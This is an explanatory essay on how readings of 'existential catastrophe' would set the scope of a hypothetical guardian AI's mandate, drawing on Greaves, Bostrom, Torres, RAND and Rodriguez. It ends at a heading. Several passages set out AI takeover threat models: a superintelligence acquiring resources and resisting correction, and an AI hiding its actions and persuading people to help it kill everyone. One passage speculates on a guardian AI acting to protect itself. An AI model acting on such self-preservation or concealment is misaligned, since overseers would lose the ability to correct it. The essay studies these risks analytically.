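# How the definition of existential catastrophe sets the breadth of a threat-blocking AI mandate

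## What a threat-blocking AI would be told to prevent

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human at almost every task) that would prevent existential catastrophes and leave all other decisions to people. An existential catastrophe is an event that would end humanity's future or ruin it permanently. People would keep their own governments, disputes and ways of life. The AI's mandate states what it must prevent and what it may do to prevent it, and could be as short as "prevent existential catastrophe and otherwise leave people alone".

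How much the AI would do under that sentence depends on what "existential catastrophe" means, and researchers use the term in several ways. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines a totalitarian dictatorship that takes over the world. Life becomes grim for most people, and a resistance forms in the hope of winning within a lifetime. It cannot win, because powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, though only the regime's inner core knows this. Suppose also that the regime kills nobody. If existential catastrophe means human extinction, a guardian AI would have no grounds to intervene and would have to leave the dictators alone along with everyone else. If the term covers any permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved, the AI should have stopped the takeover.

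Three readings of the term cover most of the disagreement. The extinction reading includes only the premature extinction of humanity or its worthy successors. The collapse reading adds any collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery. The potential reading includes any permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved, whether or not anyone dies. The philosopher Toby Ord draws nearly the same lines within his own broad definition. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord gave examples of the two that people survive. In one, a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. In the other, which he calls "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime gains global power and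 holds everyone in extremely constrained lives.

Recent work has not settled on one usage. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, acknowledges that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and dystopia, but uses the term only for extinction risk because extinction is its subject. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the destruction of humanity's long-term potential to separate the strict form of losing control over AI from the lesser forms. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define existential catastrophe as extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. In a disempowered world, people could be numerous and prosperous and still have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. Each usage suits its author's purpose, but an AI told only to prevent existential catastrophe would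 have to choose among them.

### The guardian AI as a singleton

A machine able to prevent every existential catastrophe would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if no other entity had the power to threaten its existence or thwart its plans.

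A guardian AI would probably have to meet that condition, because a rival state or AI strong enough to defeat it could go on to cause the catastrophe the guardian was meant to prevent. But Bostrom's definition concerns what the agency can do, and an agency may leave most of its powers unused. He writes that a superintelligent singleton might be virtually undetectable in everyday life, acting only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guarantee security or serve some other minimal task of government. Many kinds of independent groups could pursue their own ends under it, as they do in a liberal democracy. He also cautions against assuming that it would be as rigid as large human bureaucracies or as prone to micromanage.

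Threat-blocking is the most appealing picture of a guardian AI, but its effect on people depends on which background conditions the AI enforces. Most people would never notice it enforcing "nobody releases a virus that kills everyone," but politicians at least would fairly often notice it enforcing "no government ever becomes permanent."

Bostrom also warns that a bad singleton might last forever, given good enough surveillance and mind control, because there would be no other states to check it. When a single state goes bad, others can overtake it, intervene in it, take in its emigrants or offer a better example. A guardian AI would also lack this outside check, which is what makes a permanent dictatorship so dangerous, and under some definitions it might itself be a catastrophe.

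### Bostrom's definition and his four classes

Much of the later literature starts from the definition of existential risk in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). It defines existential risks as those that are both global and terminal, where the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

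An outcome can be terminal without being fatal. For a single person, permanent severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison are terminal outcomes, as death is, because they radically and irreversibly reduce the person's chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. On this account, a permanent world dictatorship is terminal for humanity in roughly the way a lifetime in prison is for one person.

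An endurable risk, by contrast, may be horrible, but its victims can recover from it or find ways of living with it. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, and even a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover. He grants that such a regime could be terminal for many individuals and for the groups it persecuted. A guardian AI with only this definition to act on would therefore have no authority to stop a murderous world regime that was going to fall after ten years.

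A guardian AI would also have to tell a temporary regime from a permanent one, which is hard to do at the outset. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by a given date does not prove that it never will. Greaves, however, argues that permanence need not be certain. She describes a dictatorship that is almost sure to last until humanity dies out but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, and argues that it should still count as an existential catastrophe. A guardian AI should probably use the same standard, since it could otherwise ignore nearly any regime because the regime might someday fall.

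Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. Three of them refer to posthumanity, roughly a stage at which people or their descendants have far greater capacities than present humans.

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, such as the release of an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills.
- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, for example because civilisation has collapsed and the survivors lack the easily mined coal, oil and minerals they would need to rebuild.
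- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One of Bostrom's examples is a human mind that someone has copied into a computer and that makes itself superintelligent, takes power and arranges the world to suit itself.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until little or nothing of what people value is left. This could happen if beings that spend some of their resources on play and other "hobbies" lose out to beings that spend everything on competing.

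### How the classes map onto the readings

Bangs fall under the extinction reading. The collapse reading adds the crunches that begin with a collapse, and only the potential reading covers shrieks and most whimpers. The match is approximate because Bostrom's classes depend partly on how and when the loss happens, while the three readings depend on what is left afterwards. He classes the slow destruction of a far-flung civilisation by hostile aliens as a whimper, although it could end in extinction. A badly programmed superintelligence appears in his list twice, as a bang if it wipes out humanity and as a shriek if it takes over and pursues its faulty goals.

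The most awkward case is a static world government. Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control so that it cannot be overthrown, which ends technological progress permanently. He lists this as a crunch, along with ruined societies that cannot rebuild, because in both cases people survive but never reach posthumanity. Yet the government may keep the power stations running and the population fed, and his own illustration is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content. Since nothing has collapsed, this crunch counts as an existential catastrophe only under the potential reading. Bostrom classes a more repressive world government that reaches posthumanity, but allows only a small part of the good it could contain, as a shriek. That distinction would matter little for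 a guardian AI, since in either case it would have to prevent or unseat a government.

In 2002 Bostrom thought a crunch much less probable than a bang, and gave shrieks a substantial probability. If these rough estimates are right, moving from the extinction reading to the collapse reading adds fairly little to what a guardian AI must prevent, and moving on to the potential reading adds a great deal. But the estimates were his subjective judgements, and the line between bangs and crunches was blurred. He listed nuclear war as a bang while allowing that some people might survive it and that civilisation might collapse instead.

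Each wider reading broadly includes the narrower ones. The collapse reading includes extinction by definition. The potential reading includes both extinction and collapse, on the natural assumption that humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved if it died out or lived by foraging for the rest of its existence.

Not everyone accepts that assumption. Bostrom concedes that if it were better not to exist, extinction should not count as an existential disaster. Greaves notes that some people deny that early extinction would be very bad, either because they give strong priority to preventing suffering or because of what humans do to other animals. Many of them would still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. An AI that applied the potential reading with their values might therefore try to prevent such a takeover but not a plague that killed everyone painlessly.

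The nesting can also fail if extinction means only the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, as Sienicki and Sienicki define it. If humans gave way to descendants of another species who carried on everything of value, their extinction in the biological sense would involve no great loss of potential. Sienicki and Sienicki say that an assessment allowing for such successors would have to revise the classification. The extinction reading mentions worthy successors to cover this case.

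### What the AI watches and what it may stop

The breadth of a mandate depends on what the AI must observe to fulfil it (its scope of watching) and what the AI may stop, change or forbid in doing so (its scope of action). A longer list of catastrophes to prevent tends to enlarge both, though by different amounts.

To prevent an asteroid impact, the AI would only have to track objects in space and, very rarely, deflect one. To stop an engineered virus, it might only have to keep one person from opening one vial, but it would have to watch every place where somebody could make the virus. Bostrom saw a similar difficulty with self-replicating machines too small to see, which, unlike nuclear weapons, would require neither rare isotopes nor large, recognisable factories. So even a mandate limited to preventing extinction could require surveillance of nearly everyone.

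Preventing world dictatorship calls more for action than for monitoring. A global regime is hard to overlook, though the AI would have to look closely to learn whether it is permanent, and stopping it means deciding who may govern. Gradual disempowerment is harder to watch for, because it may consist of many reasonable decisions to hand tasks to machines, with no disaster along the way. Bostrom suggests countering the competitive whimper by changing the selection pressures, for example by taxing those who spend nothing on hobbies. He adds that this may take a singleton, and that the competitive process could prove impossible to halt once under way. A guardian AI with that task would set economic policy, perhaps long before anyone could see the harm.

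Even a narrow definition can lead to harsh measures. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, and it is clear that destructive self-replicating devices will be much easier to make than defences against them. He argues that a coalition of states should restrict the technology until defences are ready, monitor its use thoroughly, and put pressure on any nation that refuses to join. He adds that if persuasion failed, the coalition should use force, even against a country that had attacked nobody. The threat is extinction, the one outcome that all three readings ordinarily count as an existential catastrophe.

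Bostrom argues that the intervention should reduce the threat to an acceptable level and go no further than that requires, and that the coalition might owe compensation to the people of the offending country. He was writing about states, but the same limit would be an obvious clause in a guardian AI's mandate. It restricts how the AI may intervene, but not which outcomes it must prevent. Even under this limit, preventing every permanent and drastic loss of potential may require far more interference than preventing only human extinction.

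The table applies the three readings to five outcomes, on the ordinary assumption that humanity's future is worth having. "In" means that a guardian AI whose mandate uses that reading would have to prevent the outcome.

| Outcome | Extinction reading | Collapse reading | Potential reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills every human, and no successors remain | In | In | In |
| Civilisation collapses, and the survivors remain foragers for good | Out | In | In |
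| A world dictatorship becomes permanent, and nobody dies | Out | Out | In |
| Competition slowly removes nearly everything people value from a thriving civilisation | Out | Out | In |
| A murderous world regime falls after ten years, and humanity recovers | Out | Out | Out |

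## The narrowest mandate: prevent extinction only

A guardian AI that followed the extinction reading would leave people to deal with wars, famines, coups and persecutions, however many died, as long as enough would survive for humanity to continue. There is a good case for giving such a small job to a machine far more powerful than the people it protects, even though it may look callous.

### The case for stopping at extinction

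Extinction is final, unlike most disasters. The survivors of a war or a tyranny can rebuild, rebel or change their minds about what they want. If they found that they had given a guardian AI too narrow a mandate, they might also be able to widen it, but nobody could correct the AI's failure to prevent extinction.

Extinction can also be described without a theory of the good life. Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, and she finds that, of the existing definitions, only those based on extinction qualify. She doubts that this is a good enough reason for researchers to prefer them. Being purely descriptive may matter more when an AI will act on the definition, because an AI can check whether anyone is alive, but someone would have to tell it what humanity's potential is before it could check whether most of that potential had been lost.

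People disagree deeply about what it would mean to fulfill humanity's potential. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) contrasts transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome people's present biological limits, with anarcho-primitivists, who might hold that life will reach its full potential only when people return to hunting and gathering. No fact would settle this dispute, so an AI protecting humanity's potential would have to choose between these views or impose some compromise. An AI that only prevented extinction could let both groups pursue their own goals.

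Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a related complaint about research on existential risk in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the dominant approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of value and relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. (Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.) Cremer and Kemp would study human extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Their complaint is about an academic field, but it would apply more strongly to a guardian AI, which could impose its assumptions on everyone.

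Opposition to extinction is much broader than agreement about humanity's potential. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that its signatories included academics, politicians, philanthropists and people from civil society as well as technology executives. Signing a sentence takes little commitment, and some philosophers doubt that extinction would be bad at all. Still, so mixed a group seems unlikely to agree on what humanity's potential consists of.

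Swoboda and colleagues also propose that "existential risk" should mainly mean the risk of extinction, because the debate about AI already concentrates on extinction. This argument is weaker because it relies on how people talk, and not everyone talks that way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

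The narrow mandate would also keep the AI out of most politics and culture. The AI would take no position on constitutions, borders or religions unless a dispute over them threatened human extinction. People who distrust one another could therefore accept the same AI as a guardian.

### From "the human species" to "intelligent, sentient life"

Greaves begins with the simplest definition, Candidate Definition 1.1, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is "the extinction of the human species". She then looks for cases it misclassifies and revises it to fit them.

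The definition of existential catastrophe should include only premature extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down to a state in which nothing can live. If people lasted as long as physics allowed, their extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

The mandate's wording also has to change to allow for evolution. People's descendants could change so much that biologists would class them as another species, without anyone dying early. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction, and imagines a species that evolves from ours over millions of years and is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. Under the original wording, a guardian AI would have to prevent that, presumably by controlling who had children with whom.

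Greaves applies the same reasoning to genetically enhanced people, artificial intelligence and a mutated competitor species. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, replacing humans with any of these need not be a catastrophe if the newcomers have the two properties that make humans special. These are intelligence, which has let people develop technology and might let them settle other planets, and sentience, particularly a high capacity for well-being. She therefore changes the phrase "the human species" to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

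The qualifier "on Earth" is wrong too. If Earth became uninhabitable after people had settled other planets and were living just as well there, that would be no catastrophe. If all life from Earth died out, a flourishing, unrelated alien civilisation far away would not make the loss any smaller. The definition therefore has to refer to where life came from, regardless of where it lives. Greaves ends with Candidate Definition 1.2, on which an existential catastrophe is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

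She considers this the best definition in terms of extinction, though too narrow to cover everything that worries researchers. As an instruction to an AI, the repaired wording has the further drawback of requiring judgement, whereas the AI could apply the first wording more or less by counting people.

### What the repairs leave the AI to decide

To call an extinction premature, the AI needs some idea of when humanity ought to end. If the baseline is the longest survival that physics allows, almost every extinction is premature, including one that people choose. Bostrom mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop reproducing. He thinks they are very unlikely to succeed, and would count such an ending as a disaster only if it were a mistake. If people did peacefully and freely choose to die out this way, the AI would have to decide whether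 the choice was a mistake and, if so, whether to force them to have children.

The baseline could instead be how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. This would require a forecast over thousands or millions of years and a rule for how much earlier than forecast counts as premature. The choice of baseline matters for slow declines but hardly matters for a plague or a machine takeover in this century, because either would come far too early on any plausible view.

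The phrase "intelligent, sentient" is harder to apply. Torres asks whether intelligent life would have ended if a long volcanic winter killed all humans and spared the chimpanzees. Greaves's account of what makes humans special suggests that it would, but the AI would need to know how much intelligence is enough. With machines, it would also need to know whether they feel anything, because humanity's replacement by unconscious machines would be extinction, while replacement by conscious machines that behaved in exactly the same way could be succession. In a footnote, Greaves allows that even a takeover by non-sentient AI that ended humanity need not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. A guardian AI that followed her reasoning would have to predict what the other AI would do after ending humanity.

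Torres describes a case in which the repaired definition seems to give the wrong result. Someone copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer, and the copy multiplies into a society of minds that make themselves superintelligent. They exterminate humanity, settle the cosmos and flourish. If these minds are sentient, then intelligent, sentient life from Earth has survived and prospered, and a guardian AI that applied Candidate Definition 1.2 literally would have no reason to save anyone. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction. A sentient guardian AI might even count as a successor itself, in which case it could let every human die and still satisfy the definition by surviving.

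Torres tentatively defines the threatened group as the current population or any future population that we care about. This gives the expected answer in both cases, since we would presumably care about the wiser species but not the extremist's copies. But the AI would then have to work out what people care about and whose view counts when they disagree. The term "worthy successors" in the extinction reading has the same weakness.

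A mandate could avoid much of the difficulty by forbidding anyone to kill off the people alive at the time, regardless of who would replace them, while allowing gradual and voluntary change. It would permit evolution and enhancement but prohibit the extremist's massacre. The AI would still face hard cases, such as a population that dwindles over several generations because people prefer the company of machines. It would have to judge whether they had really chosen this, but it would not have to rank humans against their replacements.

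### What the AI would have to watch

Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in 2025, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, described his team's attempt to work out whether an AI could cause human extinction. The team began with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe them out. It reckoned that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would therefore fall short of extinction, because it would leave more than 800,000 alive.

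Sienicki and Sienicki set a similar standard. They argue that evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster counts as evidence that it could cause extinction only once someone explains why intervention, adaptation and survival in scattered places would all fail. They also distinguish completed extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce. A guardian AI would have to prevent that loss too, so it would have to watch for anything that could make everyone infertile, even if it killed nobody.

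Engineered pathogens can probably come close to this standard. *Extinction of the human species* found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. But the RAND team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could spread it rapidly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

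Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, might overcome part of that obstacle. In 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because they would probably evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. An isolated community that turned away every visitor could still lose its crops. Nobody has made such bacteria, and estimates of the extinction risk from engineered pathogens in general differ widely. According to the review, one pair of specialists thought extinction extremely unlikely, while Ord put the chance as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Extinction by this route is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

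A few people might want to cause human extinction. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the cult hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. By RAND's reckoning, that might be enough people to revive the species. If so, the plan, carried out exactly as intended, would not have been an existential catastrophe under the extinction reading. A guardian AI would have had grounds to stop it only because a weapon that killed everyone else might well have killed the cult too.

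The evidence that rival superintelligences could cause extinction is mostly argument. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument that people cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI, and that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. An AI that could improve itself might then become too capable for people to correct. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, which even people hiding on a remote island would not survive.

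Vermeer's team thought that an AI would need four things to kill everyone:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

The team considered it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but held that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This conflicts with Bostrom's example, in which people die because the machine is indifferent to them. The difference may arise because the team studied extinction by nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Each would probably leave scattered survivors, and an AI would be very unlikely to hunt them down unintentionally. An AI able to rebuild the planet's surface for some other purpose might kill everyone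 without having to search for survivors.

As of September 2026, AI systems did not seem able to do either. Axios cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, although some AI agents had recently acted maliciously on their own. Estimates for future systems vary widely. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of doom while calling all such figures wild guesses, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.99 per cent. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. The question combined the two outcomes, so it is not possible to tell from the results how many researchers expected extinction.

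Self-replicating machines are even more speculative. In 2002 Bostrom roughly ranked the most likely causes of extinction and put deliberate misuse of these machines first. Bacteria-sized robots could eat the biosphere, poison it, or block out the sun. He worried less about accidents, since engineers could make the machines depend on a rare chemical or keep them in sealed environments. Such robots could clearly kill everyone if they can be built, but in 2025 *Extinction of the human species* still listed the atom-by-atom manufacturing they would require as theoretical and undeveloped. The review nevertheless considers that technologies not yet developed may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, so a guardian AI could not work from a fixed list of threats.

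RAND's study adds a less familiar extinction threat: greenhouse gases that industry can make and that are far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. The study found that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. A guardian AI with the narrow mandate could therefore ignore coal-fired power stations but would have to monitor certain chemical plants.

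The evidence for extinction is weakest for nuclear war. The RAND team considered an AI that fired all the warheads in the world, more than 12,000, and concluded that some people would most likely survive. Even if the AI chose targets to produce as much smoke as possible, the attack would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The review also considers direct extinction unlikely, but cites a model in which a war between the United States and Russia kills more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Nielsen, however, thinks the immediate deaths, darkened skies and collapse of infrastructure could together at least plausibly threaten extinction.

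A guardian AI that agreed with RAND would have no direct reason to prevent a war that killed five billion people, but it might have an indirect one. According to the review, a world recovering from nuclear war would be less able to deal with other threats, such as an approaching asteroid. That matters less if a guardian AI can deal with them, but the war could destroy the AI's computers and power supply. The AI might then prevent nuclear war to protect itself.

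### A surviving but enslaved humanity

The main objection to the narrow mandate is that it would be satisfied even if humanity survived in permanent slavery, for example under the world dictatorship that Greaves imagines.

A defender might reply that people can deal with such evils themselves. They have resisted, outlasted and overthrown tyrants before, but nobody can recover from extinction. An AI with the power to remove governments would have to judge which ones deserved it, and people might be unable to overrule it if it judged badly. It would be safer for the AI to prevent only extinction and leave people to deal with other evils.

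This is a good reply if the evil will eventually end. It fails if the evil is permanent, because a regime becomes permanent when its subjects lose the means to remove it. In Greaves's example of a secretly permanent dictatorship, people might rationally hope for liberation for the rest of history, given the evidence they had. A guardian AI would probably know that the regime was permanent, since the regime depends on a powerful AI system and the guardian would have to watch such systems closely. But its mandate wouldn't require it to tell anyone. If the regime had a 1 per cent chance of falling, as in another of her examples, accepting the reply would mean staking the whole future on that chance.

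The defender could say instead that people should stop a dictatorship before it becomes permanent, and that the guardian AI would make this easier because an aspiring world dictator would want a superintelligence, and the guardian AI would block any superintelligence that could kill everyone. But a less powerful AI could run a police state. The guardian AI could also end up helping the regime, because it would disarm rebels who threatened to release a deadly plague but leave the secret police alone.

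Defenders of the narrow mandate would be more consistent if they admitted that people could not always cope, and argued that an AI with authority over governments would be more dangerous than the dictatorships it prevented. Their case would then depend on how likely a permanent dictatorship is and how far people could trust an AI with the power to prevent one.

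## Adding collapses from which humanity never recovers

Besides extinction, the collapse reading includes the outcome in which civilisation falls and the survivors' descendants never rebuild it. Greaves lists this among the cases that a definition based on extinction misses. In her example, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges.

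The case for adding this outcome is largely that far fewer people would live in the future. If eight million foragers permanently replaced today's roughly eight billion people, each later generation would be about a thousandth the size of ours. The foragers would also have no defence against a large asteroid, so they would probably die out sooner than a technological civilisation would. If extinction is terrible mainly because it removes the future, permanent collapse is almost as terrible for the same reason. The argument is weaker for people who object to extinction because of the deaths, or because they want the human line to continue. It would not persuade the anarcho-primitivists Torres describes, who might regard foraging as humanity's fulfilment.

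After such a collapse, a guardian AI that followed only the extinction reading could protect a few thousand foragers from asteroids and plagues for a million years without ever teaching them to farm.

In 2002 Bostrom classed unrecovered collapse as a "crunch". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he replaced that class with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Under permanent stagnation, civilisation might collapse and never recover, collapse repeatedly, or level off without collapsing. The collapse reading includes unrecovered collapse and arguably repeated collapse, but not levelling off.

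### What "irrecoverable" could mean

Researchers who ask whether humanity would recover rarely define recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that the word has no standard definition, and a guardian AI would need one.

The lowest plausible standard for recovery is a return to farming. A world that resumed farming but never advanced further would count as recovered, even though it would have lost nearly everything whose loss makes permanent collapse seem as bad as extinction. A return to industry is a stricter standard, and a world permanently stuck at the level of the Roman Empire would not meet it.

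An even stricter standard for recovery is a return to continued growth. A society that rebuilt its factories and then stalled would count as unrecovered, which is hard to reconcile with leaving Bostrom's plateau out of the definition. Two societies could be equally rich and equally stagnant, and the AI would have to regard one as an existential catastrophe only because it had collapsed earlier in its history.

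*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse. If nuclear weapons mark that level, recovery means regaining roughly early twentieth-century technology. A civilisation that recovered in this sense would soon face the same dangers again.

The mandate would also need a limit on how long recovery can take, or a decision to set none. The city of Rome once had a million inhabitants. According to Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on a chapter by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, the city did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the western empire fell. With a limit of 1,000 years, an AI would have classed Rome's decline as irrecoverable. With no limit, a collapse that delayed recovery by 10,000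 years would not count, though the delay would span about 400 generations. A long limit makes sense if the mandate exists to protect the very long future, but it does little for people born before the recovery.

Some permanent losses fall outside the collapse reading, whatever standard it uses. Greaves describes a case in which extreme climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction closer. Most of the people who could have lived never would, but the smaller population might keep its industry and go on inventing things, in which case civilization would not have collapsed.

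### Whether the survivors would die out

A collapse could lead to extinction if the survivors failed to feed themselves or find one another. In a 2020 analysis, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes of different sizes and judged how likely the resulting collapse was to cause extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once, for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government.

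| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter or similar | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| Between 99.999% and 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

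She is optimistic partly because a catastrophe would leave supplies behind. She expects food stocks and other goods to keep a reduced population alive for between a year and a decade, while people learn to farm, fish or forage. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. As evidence against her optimism, she cites the Franklin expedition, whose trained and well-supplied members slowly died in the Arctic because they did not know how the local Inuit hunted.

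The rest of the argument depends on how survivors would be spread out. Suppose that eight million people live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99 per cent chance for each, it rises to 45 per cent, but Rodriguez thought it implausible that a group that large would be so likely to die out.

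The calculation is reliable only if each group's fate is independent of the others', as she acknowledges. A drought in one region has little bearing on the harvest in another, but a long worldwide winter or a pathogen that persists in the environment would threaten every group at once. The calculation is therefore least reassuring for the causes of collapse that most concern a guardian AI.

Her turning point is also more pessimistic than the RAND team's view that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The two can be partly reconciled. Rodriguez put the minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity, at only 100 to 1,000. A few thousand people living together might therefore survive, while the same number scattered over several continents could lose one small group after another to bad harvests and disease.

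### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Under the collapse reading, humanity must recover as well as survive to avoid an existential catastrophe. Rodriguez wrote a companion analysis of rebuilding in 2019 and 2020, and published it more than two years later as a rough draft, with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She assumed, pessimistically, that people had lost both industry and farming, and asked whether they would develop them again as they had before.

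She thought farming would very probably return. After the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world independently domesticated plants and animals at around the same time. This suggests that farming depends more on a stable, mild climate than on luck.

Industry is harder to judge because it has arisen only once. Trade spread British methods so quickly that no other region had time to industrialise independently, so the single case is weaker evidence of rarity than it looks. Some historians also think other regions came close. Song China, for example, had the blast furnace, movable type and water-powered textile machinery, and its growth stalled when the dynasty fell in the thirteenth century. Other historians think Britain's combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention was exceptional.

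Rodriguez quantified this uncertainty by assuming that industrialisation was equally likely to happen in any given year. Her best guess was that the right conditions arise about once in 10,000 years of farming, with a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000 years. A pessimistic version, which assumed that only one history in ten would have industrialised as early as ours did, gave an expected wait of 90,000 years. Industrialisation has happened only once, which is too little evidence to tell which version is closer to the truth.

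Survivors would not repeat history exactly, because they would have our ruins and our books. Rodriguez counted about 2.6 million libraries in the world. About 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts longest. She recognised that examples alone are not always enough. People mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon was standing in Rome the whole time. Written instructions should help, but less with skills such as surgery that people learn mainly by practice.

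The strongest reason for pessimism is that earlier generations have used much of the easily reached fuel. A Happier World argues that 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise if coal were difficult to reach. Rodriguez was less worried about fuel. One American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. She pointed out that survivors could also make charcoal from wood. She thought there might be enough fuel for one recovery or a few, but was much less sure about many. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the chance of recovery at about 95 per cent with accessible coal and about 90 per cent without it, which means that losing the coal would double the chance of failure from about 5 to about 10 per cent.

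Allowing for leftover goods and knowledge, Rodriguez estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She then put the chance of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent by calculating how likely humanity was to survive that long. She assumed a natural extinction risk of about 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted.

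These odds cover only whether people would live long enough to rebuild, assuming that they eventually would. They leave out permanent collapse in which people survive but never rebuild. By the time she published the draft, Rodriguez had become more worried about this outcome, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

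Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, reached a similar overall view in a book chapter. According to his summary in a comment beneath the transcript of A Happier World's video, collapse leading to extinction and collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but nobody can rule them out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse than ours. A guardian AI applying the collapse reading would have no reason to prevent worse systems from dominating, as long as industry recovered.

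### Why a cautious AI would guard against every large collapse

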